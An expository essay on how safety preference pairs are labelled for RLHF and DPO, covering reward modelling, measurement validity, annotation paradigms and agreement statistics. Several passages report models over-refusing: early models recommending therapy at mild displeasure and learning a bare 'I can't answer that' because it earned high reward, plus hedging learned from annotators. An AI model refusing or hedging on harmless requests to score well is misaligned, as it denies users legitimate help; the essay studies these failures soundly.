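# Do safety preference pairs teach the intended safety judgement, or only annotators' intuitions?

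## How a safety judgement becomes a preference pair

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses to it. An annotator marks the better one as the chosen response and the other as the rejected response. Developers train language models on tens of thousands of these pairs so that the models write more like the chosen responses and less like the rejected ones. In a safety preference pair, "better" should mean "safer". Annotators are usually human contractors. An AI system that does the same job is called an AI grader.

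The practice comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that researchers wanted an alternative to hand-written rewards because success is hard to define formally and systems exploit gaps in the definition, for instance by quitting a game early to avoid losing points. In 2011 two groups independently proposed inferring the goal from comparisons between behaviours. Such methods now fall under a later, broader term, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became a standard way of training chat models. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an early use of it at the AI company Anthropic. They expected human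 feedback to help most where people have intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate".

A developer usually has a written policy that sets out which outputs count as safe, and may want the labels to follow it. The intended judgement on a pair is the verdict that the people who wrote the policy would give after careful reading. An annotator may instead use annotator intuition, her own sense of what is safe, because her instructions don't cover the case, are unclear, or weren't followed. The dataset records the same kind of label either way.

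### One pair, from policy to label

Suppose a user writes late at night that everything has fallen apart, and asks which medicines in the cabinet would be most dangerous to combine. In response A, the model acknowledges how bad things sound, names no medicine, asks whether the user is safe right now, and gives a crisis line number. Response B is a single sentence declining to help.

The example and its written policy are fictional. The policy has two clauses: the model must not give information that would help people hurt themselves, and it should respond to signs of distress with care and point towards support. Both responses satisfy the first clause, but only A satisfies the second, so the intended judgement is A. Real policies are similar. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the company's model to refuse such a request,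 de-escalate, and guide the user towards support.

The intended judgement can be missing before anyone sees a pair, because the policy may not cover the case. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company writes its public policy. The policy supplements its general rules with short examples, usually with a compliant and a violating reply, often on hard prompts near a boundary. In one example, a user requests a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant reply supplies the plan, while the violating one first presses the user to justify the venture ethically. OpenAI includes only a few such examples and says that the public document omits some internal policy distinctions. If the fictional policy lacked its second clause, its writers might well disagree about A and B, and there would be no intended judgement for a label to match.

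Next the developer turns the policy into guidelines, the instructions that annotators read. Suppose the guidelines say "choose the response less likely to cause harm". This omits the clause about distress, so a conscientious annotator could now pick B on the ground that one sentence of refusal can hardly hurt anyone. Guidelines can also depart from a developer's priorities on purpose. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that when OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, it put helpfulness to the user first where it conflicted with harmlessness, because the alternative required design decisions that it left for later. For the final evaluations, OpenAI asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

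The annotator then reads the pair. She may hurry, misread, or disagree with the guidelines. She may also lack context. OpenAI's 2026 account of sensitive conversations notes that a request which looks ordinary by itself can mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress. If the interface shows her only the last message, she is judging a different case from the one the policy's writers had in mind. The question she is asked may also fit the pair badly. Bai and colleagues largely let their annotators define "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves, and collected harmlessness data by having annotators provoke the model and then pick the *more harmful* of two responses. Neither A nor B contains anything dangerous, so her answer to that question would depend on whether she counts coldness as a harm.

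Her answer becomes a label that leaves out her reasons. One annotator may choose A because the guidelines require care for the user, another because A is longer, and a third because B struck her as rude, but all three choices get the same label. The dataset usually leaves out the strength of the preference too. Bai and colleagues collected that information, discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences, and gave the rest equal weight.

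One reading can also produce many labels. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, then split each ranking into pairs, six for a ranking of four and 36 for a ranking of nine. A response misplaced in a ranking of nine appears in eight of those pairs. To save money, they had only one annotator label most comparisons, so there was usually no second reading that might have exposed the mistake.

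### From labels to a trained model

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the response's score. Developers fit it to preference pairs, most often with the Bradley-Terry model, which connects scores to choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Solving for the difference gives $r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, the logarithm of the odds. If annotators prefer the warm reply 75% of the time, the odds are three to one and the score difference is $\ln 3$, about 1.10. At 90%, the difference is $\ln 9$, about 2.20.

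Fitting adjusts the reward model to minimize the loss $-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over all pairs. When the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. When A leads by 1.10, the loss is 0.29 for a label favouring A and 1.39 for a label favouring B. If a pair has three labels for A and one for B, the average loss is lowest at exactly that lead. But with only one label per pair, a 75% preference doesn't appear in the data for that pair, and the estimate has to draw on similar pairs. A lead of 1.10 reflects how often people choose A, not how much safer A is, and it might arise because three quarters of the annotators firmly preferred A or because every annotator was wavering.

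The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 1.10 for A and 0 for B fit the labels exactly as well as −5.00 and −6.10. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that two reward functions predict the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

Of two more responses to the same user, C lists a dangerous combination and adds a crisis line, while D lists only the combination. C is better, and the label "C chosen" has the same form as "A chosen". If 75% of annotators prefer C to D, the score difference is again 1.10. The data don't distinguish "bad against worse" from "good against better", so a developer who wants to know whether the chosen response was acceptable has to ask the annotator a separate question. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their scores by a constant so that responses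 written by their annotators averaged zero. This sets the zero point of the whole scale, but it cannot show whether C was acceptable.

In the last step of RLHF, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards higher scores. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

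The reward model learns whatever predicts the labels, including shortcut features, which are surface traits such as length or an apology that accompany the chosen response without making it safe. Ouyang and colleagues suspected a similar problem when InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. They had told annotators to reward epistemic humility, and the annotators may have rewarded hedging, which the reward model then learned. The language model may also generalise in a way nobody intended. OpenAI lists this among the reasons its models depart from its written policy, noting that a model can produce the right outputs in training "for unintended reasons" and then misbehave in situations unlike those it trained on.

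Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. It takes as a response's implicit score

$$\hat r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model near its start. Substituting this score into the Bradley-Terry formula yields a loss that training can apply to the language model directly. With $\beta = 1$, a model that has doubled the probability of the warm reply and halved that of the refusal has an implicit difference of $\ln 4$, which corresponds to an 80% preference for the warm reply. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and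 lowers that of the rejected one, with more force when the current implicit scores put the two in the wrong order. The label matters as much as before. If the annotator marked B, DPO pushes the model towards the curt refusal. What the developer gives up is a stand-alone reward model, which Kaufmann and colleagues count as an advantage of the two-stage method because one can evaluate it in isolation.

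### Reliability and validity

A reward model can fit its data well without showing whether the data reflect the intended safety judgement or only annotators' intuitions. Bai and colleagues used differences in reward model scores to predict how often annotators would prefer one response over another, then compared the predictions with the annotators' actual choices. The predictions matched closely for a model they trained only on helpfulness data, and were slightly underconfident for one they trained on both helpful and harmless data. This is a good result, but it measures only how well the scores predict annotators' choices. If the annotators relied on intuition, a reward model that predicts their choices accurately has learned to model that intuition.

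Social scientists have a vocabulary for this gap, which *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought to computer science. Many things that people want to measure, such as socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness, are constructs. Nobody can observe them directly, so researchers infer them from something observable, using assumptions that may be wrong. Safety under a written policy is a construct in this sense, and the annotator's label is the measurement.

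Reliability concerns whether repeating a measurement gives a similar result. Jacobs and Wallach focus on test-retest reliability, the extent to which measurements taken at different times agree when the construct has not changed. They give the example of a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 under a statistical model of teacher effectiveness and 96 the following year. Their definition excludes agreement between different raters, but preference pairs require it, so reliability here covers both whether the same annotator makes the same choice between A and B a month later and whether a second annotator, seeing them for the first time, agrees.

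Validity concerns whether the labels capture what they are meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects, several of which apply directly here. A measurement has content validity if it covers the whole construct, so guidelines that omit the clause about distress lack it. A measurement lacks discriminant validity if it picks up some other construct, as it would if annotators were really marking politeness. It has convergent validity if it agrees with other measurements whose validity is already established, such as a careful expert review. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparison with a poorly validated measurement gives a false sense of security.

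*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on AI graders, links random errors to reliability and systematic errors to validity. Random errors tend to cancel out over enough measurements, but systematic errors remain. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with height. Repeated readings from an unbiased ruler average out to the true value, but self-reports on dating websites do not, because both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more. A thousand such reports would give a precise average that is too high. Similarly, if every annotator believes that refusing is always the safest course, they will all mark B today and again next month, and their labels will be perfectly reliable but wrong under the written policy every time.

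Data with low validity for one purpose can still be useful for another. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) points out that a tool that fails to measure its intended bias in language models may still measure some other bias well. Similarly, labels that don't match the written policy may still be good data on what annotators think. Whether this mismatch is a failure depends on why the developer collected the labels.

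### Three accounts of the annotator's role

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely say what annotators are for, and distinguishes three possible roles. In the *extension* model, annotators extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, so designers have no reason to keep a label they disagree with. In the *evidence* model, annotators supply independent information about a fact (is this statement about dosage true?) or about what a community believes (would most people find this offensive?), so designers who disagree have some reason to change their minds. In the *authority* model, annotators have standing to decide the matter, much as a small legislature does, and their verdict binds the designers even if it is wrong by some outside standard.

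Suppose now that an annotator marks the curt refusal, B, as better. Whether she has made a mistake depends on the account:

| Account | The label "B chosen" is faulty if | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | the policy's authors would choose A | gold labels (reference labels) that the authors set themselves |
| Evidence about a fact | A in fact does less harm to people in distress | expert knowledge; agreement among competent annotators |
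| Evidence about a community | it misreports what the annotator or her community thinks | whether the pool of annotators represents the community |
| Authority | the process was unfair, or her verdict lies outside any reasonable view of harm | how the developer selected and instructed the panel |

Whether it is a problem that labels carry "only intuition" therefore depends on what the labels are for. Under extension it is a defect, because the annotator has substituted her own view for the designers'. When the target is a fact, an intuition is as reliable as the knowledge behind it. A survey of community views needs people's unguided reactions, and under authority those reactions may be exactly what the labels are meant to capture. Coyne advises against gold labels and agreement statistics in the last two cases, because disagreement may reflect a real difference of opinion.

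However, a developer with messy labels could too easily claim afterwards that the annotators had authority all along. On Coyne's account, a lone annotator has no authority. She can acquire it only as a member of a random or representative group, and probably only if the developer has agreed to be bound by the group's decisions. One objection is that a developer who hires the annotators, writes the question and chooses how to count the answers never really gives up control. Coyne answers that governments set up independent agencies and submit to their decisions. This shows that the arrangement is possible, but the best-known early datasets did not have it, and their annotators could not claim to speak for the public. Ouyang and colleagues employed about 40 contractors and called the group "clearly not representative" of the people the models would affect. At one stage of the Anthropic project,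 roughly 20 annotators produced about 80% of the data.

Coyne places InstructGPT under extension, and the text supports him. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly by agreement with their own labels. He places the Anthropic paper under evidence because the team relied on the "wisdom of the crowd" and did not filter annotators by agreement. He also finds inconsistencies in both papers, though some of his examples are weaker than others. He faults the Anthropic team for discussing hard cases with annotators in a Slack channel, which he says would dilute their independent judgement, but the team's description of its recruitment says the channel was for ensuring fair pay and reporting problems.

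Mixing the accounts usually fails. A developer who removes annotators for disagreeing with the designers cannot also present the remaining annotators as representatives of the public. Coyne allows an exception where the designers themselves prefer to defer to something else. If the fictional policy read "respond as a competent clinician would", extending the designers' judgement would mean tracking clinical judgement, and the developer should select and test annotators for that. OpenAI's work on distressed users looks like an example. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company wrote detailed guides to ideal and undesired replies, reviewed its definitions with outside experts, and had psychiatrists and psychologists rate responses. The clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, so deferring to experts narrows the acceptable labels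 but doesn't always settle on one.

Annotators seldom learn which account of their role applies. InstructGPT's annotators were instructed to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that a person reading this cannot tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or her own conscience. Annotators will choose differently, and the dataset will mix the results. He proposes splitting annotation into separate questions, each with its own account of the annotator's role. In the distressed user's case, whether a reply contains dangerous information is a question of fact, on which a pharmacist's answer should outweigh a layman's. The tone of the reply is largely the developer's to choose. Reasonable people differ on how far a machine should involve itself in a stranger's crisis. An annotator who only marks A or B answers all three questions at once.

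## What annotators are told and what they are asked

Annotators learn from their guidelines what to count as safe, and the question they are asked determines what they judge. Researchers have tested how much each one changes annotators' answers, but mostly with social media posts and photographs rather than preference pairs, so applying the results to safety training takes some inference.

### Applying a rule or reporting a belief

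Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways to collect labels on matters where people reasonably disagree. In the *descriptive* paradigm, annotators report their own beliefs, and the dataset works like a very detailed opinion survey. In the *prescriptive* paradigm, annotators set their beliefs aside and apply a single belief that the dataset's creators wrote into the guidelines. The right choice depends on how the labels will be used. A researcher studying how views of hate speech vary needs descriptive labels, while an engineer enforcing a platform's content rules needs prescriptive ones.

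A developer with a written safety policy is usually in the engineer's position. In Coyne's terms, prescriptive labelling suits the extension account, in which annotators stand in for the designers, while descriptive labelling suits collecting evidence about what a community believes.

Both paradigms are expensive to do properly. A descriptive project needs dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item to capture the spread of opinion in a population. One project that Röttger and colleagues cite gathered toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 examples. Taking a majority vote afterwards discards the minority beliefs that the survey was meant to record. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because a careless mistake looks the same as a sincere minority view.

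A prescriptive project needs guidelines that settle every case, but nobody can write them. Even long legal definitions of hate speech leave some cases open to interpretation, so annotators have to use their own judgement. Prescriptive guidelines do make disagreement useful, because if two people apply the same rule and reach different answers, either someone misapplied it or the guidelines are inadequate, and the developer can find out which. Outsiders can also read the guidelines and object to the belief behind the data.

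Röttger and colleagues warn most strongly against failing to choose between the two paradigms. The resulting dataset neither surveys opinion in a way anyone can interpret nor applies one rule consistently. They reviewed 11 datasets on hate speech and other abuse and found two that they could not place clearly in either paradigm. Annotators for one of these were given 11 detailed criteria, which looks prescriptive, but one criterion was whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, and annotators had to decide for themselves which hashtags those were. Safety guidelines that refer to "harmful advice" or "inappropriate content" without explaining them have the same weakness.

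To illustrate the contrast, the researchers randomly divided 60 people in the UK into three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. To get difficult cases, the researchers used only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
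| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The detailed guidelines raised it from 0.20 to 0.78. The control group was given a question phrased as a rule and a definition requiring that the post be abusive and that it target a protected group or its members. They agreed with one another no more than the people who reported personal feelings, and the posts that divided one group did not differ systematically from those that divided the other. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little instruction tend to fall back on their own views. If so, annotators given a guideline such as "choose the response less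 likely to cause harm" will mostly follow their own intuitions, even though the guideline is phrased as a rule.

The prompts in the paper's appendix show that the researchers also asked the prescriptive group, but not the control group, to disregard personal feelings. This one-sentence request seems unlikely to explain a gap this large, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the guidelines. It also measured only reliability, so guidelines that misstated the intended rule could have scored just as well.

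### Asking about features and asking about violations

A developer might try to avoid the word "harmful" by breaking the written policy into factual questions. Annotators would record whether a reply names a dangerous combination of medicines and whether it gives a crisis line, and a program would use their answers to decide whether the reply is safe. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that verdicts computed this way do not match the verdicts of people who are asked directly whether the rule was broken.

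They wrote four fictional codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a pet code for an apartment building, and guidelines for comments on a discussion forum. Each code listed three features, and an item broke the code if it had any of them. A dog, for example, was unsuitable for the building if it was large, poorly groomed or aggressive in appearance. For each code the researchers gathered 2,000 photographs or comments in which at least one feature was arguably present. They then assigned participants to one of two tasks:

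- **Feature questions.** Participants said whether each of the three features was present. They did not see the code. The researchers computed a verdict for each participant, counting any "yes" as a violation.
- **Violation question.** Participants read the code and said whether the item broke it. They then marked which of the three features justified their answer.

Twenty people labelled each item under each task, which gave 40,000 verdicts per task for every code. The whole study had 3,373 participants from the United States and Canada.

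Participants found fewer violations when they judged the violation directly, although the two tasks should logically produce the same verdicts, since a large dog breaks a code that bans large dogs. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For 11 of the 12 features, participants were also less likely to mark the feature as present when they were judging a violation as well. They applied words like "large" or "short" more cautiously when a verdict depended on them.

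The differences were greatest on difficult items. Balagopalan and colleagues compared the two sets of 20 verdicts for each item and found a statistically significant difference on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. They called an item contentious if at least 20% of the participants who answered feature questions dissented from the majority verdict. The two sets of verdicts differed significantly on 63% of contentious meals.

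The way of computing the verdict can enlarge a small difference. Suppose that, for a borderline item, each of three features has a 15% chance of a "yes" from someone who is thinking about violations and a 20% chance from someone who is thinking only about features. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one "yes" is $1 - 0.85^3 \approx 39\%$ in the first case and $1 - 0.80^3 \approx 49\%$ in the second. A gap of five points per feature has become a gap of ten points in the verdict. (These percentages are invented to show the arithmetic.)

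Several explanations for the gap failed. To test whether participants who answered feature questions lacked context, since "high skin exposure" could mean one thing at the office and another at a nightclub, the researchers gave a third group the same questions along with the setting, for instance that the dogs should suit small indoor spaces. This group's verdicts still differed from the direct ones, and for meals and dogs the added context had no significant effect on average. It also made no significant difference whether the researchers asked about compliance or violation, or whether participants gave their verdict before or after assessing the features.

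Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give an item the benefit of the doubt when a wrong judgement could hurt someone. Mistakenly calling a medium-sized dog large is harmless, but wrongly banning it would matter to its owner. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against direct verdicts on new items. Models trained on feature answers were less accurate and more often predicted violations where there were none. The average loss of accuracy was as large as that from adding 20 to 40% label noise or discarding 50 to 95% of the training and validation data. For comments, switching from feature answers to direct verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the feature answers and using a larger language model improved it by only 2.1%. Results for comments varied a good deal between runs.

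This advantage arises partly because all the test labels came from the violation question, the same question whose answers the model was trained on. Balagopalan and colleagues defend this choice by saying that such systems are meant to reproduce human verdicts, but they leave open which way of judging is correct. A developer with a written policy has to decide this for each rule. The lenient verdicts are mistakes if the policy's writers want every large dog excluded, but the computed verdicts are too harsh if the writers expected people to apply the rule with some leniency.

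Balagopalan and colleagues call the feature answers "descriptive" and the direct verdicts "normative", and they count both of Röttger's paradigms as descriptive because both ask for assessments of subjective facts. The distinction is slight, because Röttger's prescriptive group read criteria for hate speech and decided whether a post met them, which is close to reading a dress code and deciding whether an outfit breaks it. It is clearer to say that Röttger and colleagues varied whose standard the annotators applied, while Balagopalan and colleagues varied whether annotators knew that a verdict was at stake.

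Both matter for a safety label. Suppose a parent asks which household medicines are most dangerous to a toddler, and the model answers with a list and advice on storage. An annotator asked whether the reply contains information that someone could misuse would have to say yes. If asked whether the reply breaks the safety policy, she would probably say no. A developer who computes safety labels from the first question risks training the model to over-refuse, that is, to decline harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Neither study tested this on preference pairs. The effect may be smaller there, because some of an annotator's strictness cancels out in the comparison if she reads both responses equally strictly.

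### How early projects put the question

Anthropic's 2022 Helpful and Harmless data is the best-known case of a project deliberately leaving harm undefined. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues explain that they wanted to evaluate training techniques rather than prescribe what "harmless" means. They also hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as good a use of money as a smaller one with more checking. The usual checks were also poorly suited to their project. A team can compare annotators against gold labels when everyone labels the same items, but these annotators were holding their own conversations with models that the researchers frequently updated. When the team had annotators review one another's work, people who often chose difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores.

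Annotators received some guidance. For the harmlessness task, the researchers asked them to make the assistant say obnoxious, offensive and harmful things. In the longer instructions for the helpfulness task, the researchers wrote that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. At an intermediate stage they sent a select group of annotators further suggestions, including to treat factual inaccuracy about important matters as harmful. They did not send these to a second group, which mainly did harmlessness tasks. The harmlessness data may therefore combine at least two ideas of harm, even apart from annotators' individual intuitions. The appendix also supports Coyne's complaint about the team's Slack channel more than the description of recruitment does, because it reports that the researchers used the channel to provide guidance and discuss difficult edge cases.

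Bai and colleagues agreed with their annotators on only about 63% of a sample of some 320 comparisons, a rate they called poor. Coin-flipping would give 50%. Leaving harm undefined seems to have contributed to the disagreement, but the figure doesn't show how much, because the sample mixed helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A later expert audit looked at the pairs themselves.

Many of Bai and colleagues' early models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. They trace this to their decision to have annotators choose the *more harmful* response. Each conversation continued from the chosen response, so from the second turn onwards both new candidates followed an exchange that had already gone wrong. The data contained plenty of responses to avoid and very few good ones. The models had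 almost no examples of sophisticated replies to harmful requests, such as explaining what is wrong with the request and trying to talk the user out of it. Replying "I can't answer that" was much easier to learn and was enough to earn a very good score.

Even with a precise definition of harm, a team could have made the same mistake by asking annotators to pick the more harmful response. Bai and colleagues partly corrected the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they recommended that others ask annotators for the better response. However, in early versions of the experiment, annotators who were trying to provoke harmful behaviour sometimes found it confusing to pick the least harmful response, which often led to errors in the data.

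Ouyang and colleagues gave the annotators for InstructGPT more direction, but they too had trouble with a general question about harm. Early in the project they asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would eventually use the output. Annotators instead answered narrower yes-or-no questions about whether the output contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected class, encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, gave harmful advice, or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. An annotator can answer some of these almost at a glance, but others still require her to judge harm for herself, such as when she decides which advice is harmful.

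These narrower questions were of limited help. Most of the problems they covered were too rare in the customer prompts to show statistically significant differences between models, and the reward model learned from annotators' overall rankings, which combine all these considerations.

The team's instructions put helpfulness first only for the training labels. An annotator comparing a useful but risky response with a safe but unhelpful one could therefore follow her instructions by preferring the risky response for training and the safe one for the final evaluation. Anyone who later pooled the two sets of labels without knowing that the instructions had changed would think she had contradicted herself.

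Even a single set of instructions can mix the paradigms. When the InstructGPT team asked annotators to rate toxicity, a middle score covered text that was slightly toxic or that some people might consider toxic, so annotators partly had to predict other people's opinions. They then ranked several outputs under a more prescriptive rule. If all the outputs were plausible continuations of the text, they were to prioritise differences in toxicity. In all remaining cases they were to use their best judgement, which left them to rely on their own intuition.

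Annotators may not notice this mixture. All 19 who answered a satisfaction survey agreed or strongly agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. Yet InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Some of that disagreement must come from pairs of responses that were close in quality, but the rate suggests that people can find instructions clear and still apply them differently.

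BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, two public datasets from researchers at Peking University, changed the format by separating the safety label from the helpfulness preference. For the distressed user, annotators could record that the warm reply and the curt refusal are both safe and that the warm one is more helpful. They could also mark both responses in a pair as unsafe, which an ordinary preference label cannot express. Separate questions make it easier to see what an annotator meant, but whose idea of safety she applied still depends on the guidelines.

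These designs date from the first years of the method, and outsiders often cannot check what replaced them. In 2023 Balagopalan and colleagues noted that developers voluntarily disclose little about their labelling procedures, and proposed that anyone who produces a dataset or model publish the prompts annotators saw. The guides OpenAI wrote for its 2025 work on sensitive conversations point towards prescriptive labelling.

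### When the harm categories do not fit

Tighter guidelines assume that the developer already knows which harms to list. *Just a Strange Pic*, a 2025 Google study by Wang, Díaz and colleagues, examined what people do when the listed harms do not match what bothers them. The researchers recruited 637 annotators of varied age, gender and ethnicity to rate AI-generated images alongside the prompts that had produced them. The 1,000 prompts and images came from a collection built by deliberately trying to elicit harmful pictures. Each annotator saw about 50 images and rated how harmful they found each one and how harmful others would find it. They also chose from fixed categories such as bias, violence and sexual content. Comments were optional, and the researchers analysed the 5,372 they received.

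Many of the annotators' comments fell outside the categories. They mentioned fear 233 times, often about images they had not marked as harmful. They also read meaning into technical faults, and one took a distorted face as a sign of pain. Although told to concentrate on the image, they judged the prompt too. Some noted that a racist prompt had produced a harmless picture, so they had at least distinguished between the two. When an image raised several concerns, annotators seemed to give nudity more weight than stereotypes or violence, although the instructions did not rank them.

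Ratings also depended on who might be harmed. On a scale from 0 to 4, men gave an average of 0.77 for harm to themselves and 1.13 for harm to others, while women gave 0.98 and 1.21. White annotators' two averages differed by 0.34 and Black annotators' by 0.14. The difference between men and women remained almost the same after the researchers removed sexual and gender-related images, so it was not simply due to women reacting to pictures of women. An annotator asked to pick "the more harmful response" in a preference pair faces the same ambiguity about who might be harmed, and she cannot record whom she had in mind.

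Wang and colleagues also looked for moral reasoning in the comments by having an AI model, GPT-4o, identify references to six moral concerns, such as care for others and "purity", which is linked to disgust. It found moral language in 24.4% of the comments and 7.0% of the image prompts. Comments it classed under care, equality or purity came with higher harm ratings, and those under care or purity also came with slightly lower agreement among annotators.

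These results deserve caution because the classifier was poor. On Reddit posts that trained people had already labelled, it missed more than half of the examples of every concern, and only 31% of the posts it flagged for purity were flagged correctly. The researchers may well be right that disgust influences judgements of harm, and the comments they quote support this somewhat, but the classifier's results add little evidence for it.

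They therefore argue for more flexible guidelines that leave room for emotional and cultural context. They present this as a complement to evaluation against a written policy, which they accept is useful for design and regulation. Their case is strongest where the policy is incomplete, because annotators working under tight guidelines can agree almost perfectly and still overlook a harm the guidelines don't list. Free-text comments give annotators a way to report such harms.

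The study is less convincing as an argument for looser *labels*. It did not compare groups working under different guidelines, so it cannot show that flexible ones would produce better data. Some of the behaviour it documents is what a developer would want guidelines to prevent. If one annotator marks a distorted face as harmful and another ignores the distortion, their labels give a model inconsistent training on image quality. OpenAI also found that imprecise instructions had led language models to refuse in a judgmental tone. Several of the study's own recommendations would make the task more structured: separate questions about harm to oneself and harm to others, a separate assessment of image quality, and primary and secondary labels for images that raise more than one concern.

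For a developer who wants labels to follow a written policy, the reasonable arrangement is to have annotators apply the guidelines even where they disagree, and explain their objections in free-form comments. The policy writers could then decide whether an objection reveals a gap. They would need to use the comments to find possible problems, not to count how many annotators object, because people comment at very different rates. In the Google study, a third of the annotators wrote no comments, while 90 people, about one in seven, each commented on more than 20 images and together supplied at least a third of all the comments.

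## What agreement between annotators shows

When two annotators read the same pair and choose different responses, at least one of them has missed the intended judgement. A developer can discover this by collecting a second label, without consulting an expert or the written policy. Yet *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found no agreement statistics in the methodology sections of most major RLHF papers. Where researchers do report agreement, the figure depends heavily on the statistic they chose and the question they asked.

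### Agreement beyond chance

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. It can mislead when one label is much commoner than the other, as "safe" usually is. Suppose two annotators label 100 responses:

| | Second annotator: safe | Second annotator: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: safe | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| First annotator: unsafe | 8 | 2 | 10 |
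| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 responses. But each of them calls 90% of the responses safe, so even if their answers had nothing to do with the content, both would answer "safe" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and "unsafe" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Chance alone would give 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.11$$

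Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the same 84% agreement had come from 42 responses that both annotators called safe and 42 that both called unsafe, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.68.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of AI graders, warns that kappa can be low when most labels fall in one category, even if graders usually agree, and recommends reporting raw agreement as well. That is sensible, but the low kappa in this example reflects a real problem, because the second annotator agreed with the first on only two of the ten responses the first called unsafe. The 84% raw agreement is therefore of very little use if the labels are meant to find unsafe responses.

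Annotators sometimes reject too few items to show whether they would reject the same ones. In *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a test of whether AI assistants know when to set aside a user's remembered preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of situations. This isn't safety data, but the arithmetic is the same. On one question, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199, so observed and chance agreement were both 99.5% and kappa was 0. On another, both said yes for all 400 situations, which makes kappa zero divided by zero. Neither result suggests careless work. A third question was more worrying because the annotators rejected three and six of the 400 situations, with no overlap. Agreement was 97.75% and kappa was −0.010.

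Percentage agreement and kappa can rank the same annotators in opposite orders. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests AI counsellors, an AI grader agreed with one human annotator on 86.8% of replies and with another on 80.0%, but the kappas were 0.327 for the first and 0.387 for the second. The reported precision and recall imply that the first annotator called 82 of 91 replies harmful and the second 67 of 90, so the grader would agree with the first more often by chance. The first annotator considered nine replies harmless, and the grader agreed on four of them.

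Cohen's kappa applies only to two annotators. The main alternatives differ in the data they accept and in how they estimate chance:

| Statistic | Suitable data | Chance estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Any labels, two annotators at a time | None |
| Cohen's kappa | Two annotators who label the same items with unordered categories | Each annotator's own label rates |
| Fleiss' kappa | Several annotators, the same number of labels for every item, unordered categories | Label rates pooled over everyone |
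| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of annotators, missing labels, categories or scales | Labels pooled over everyone |

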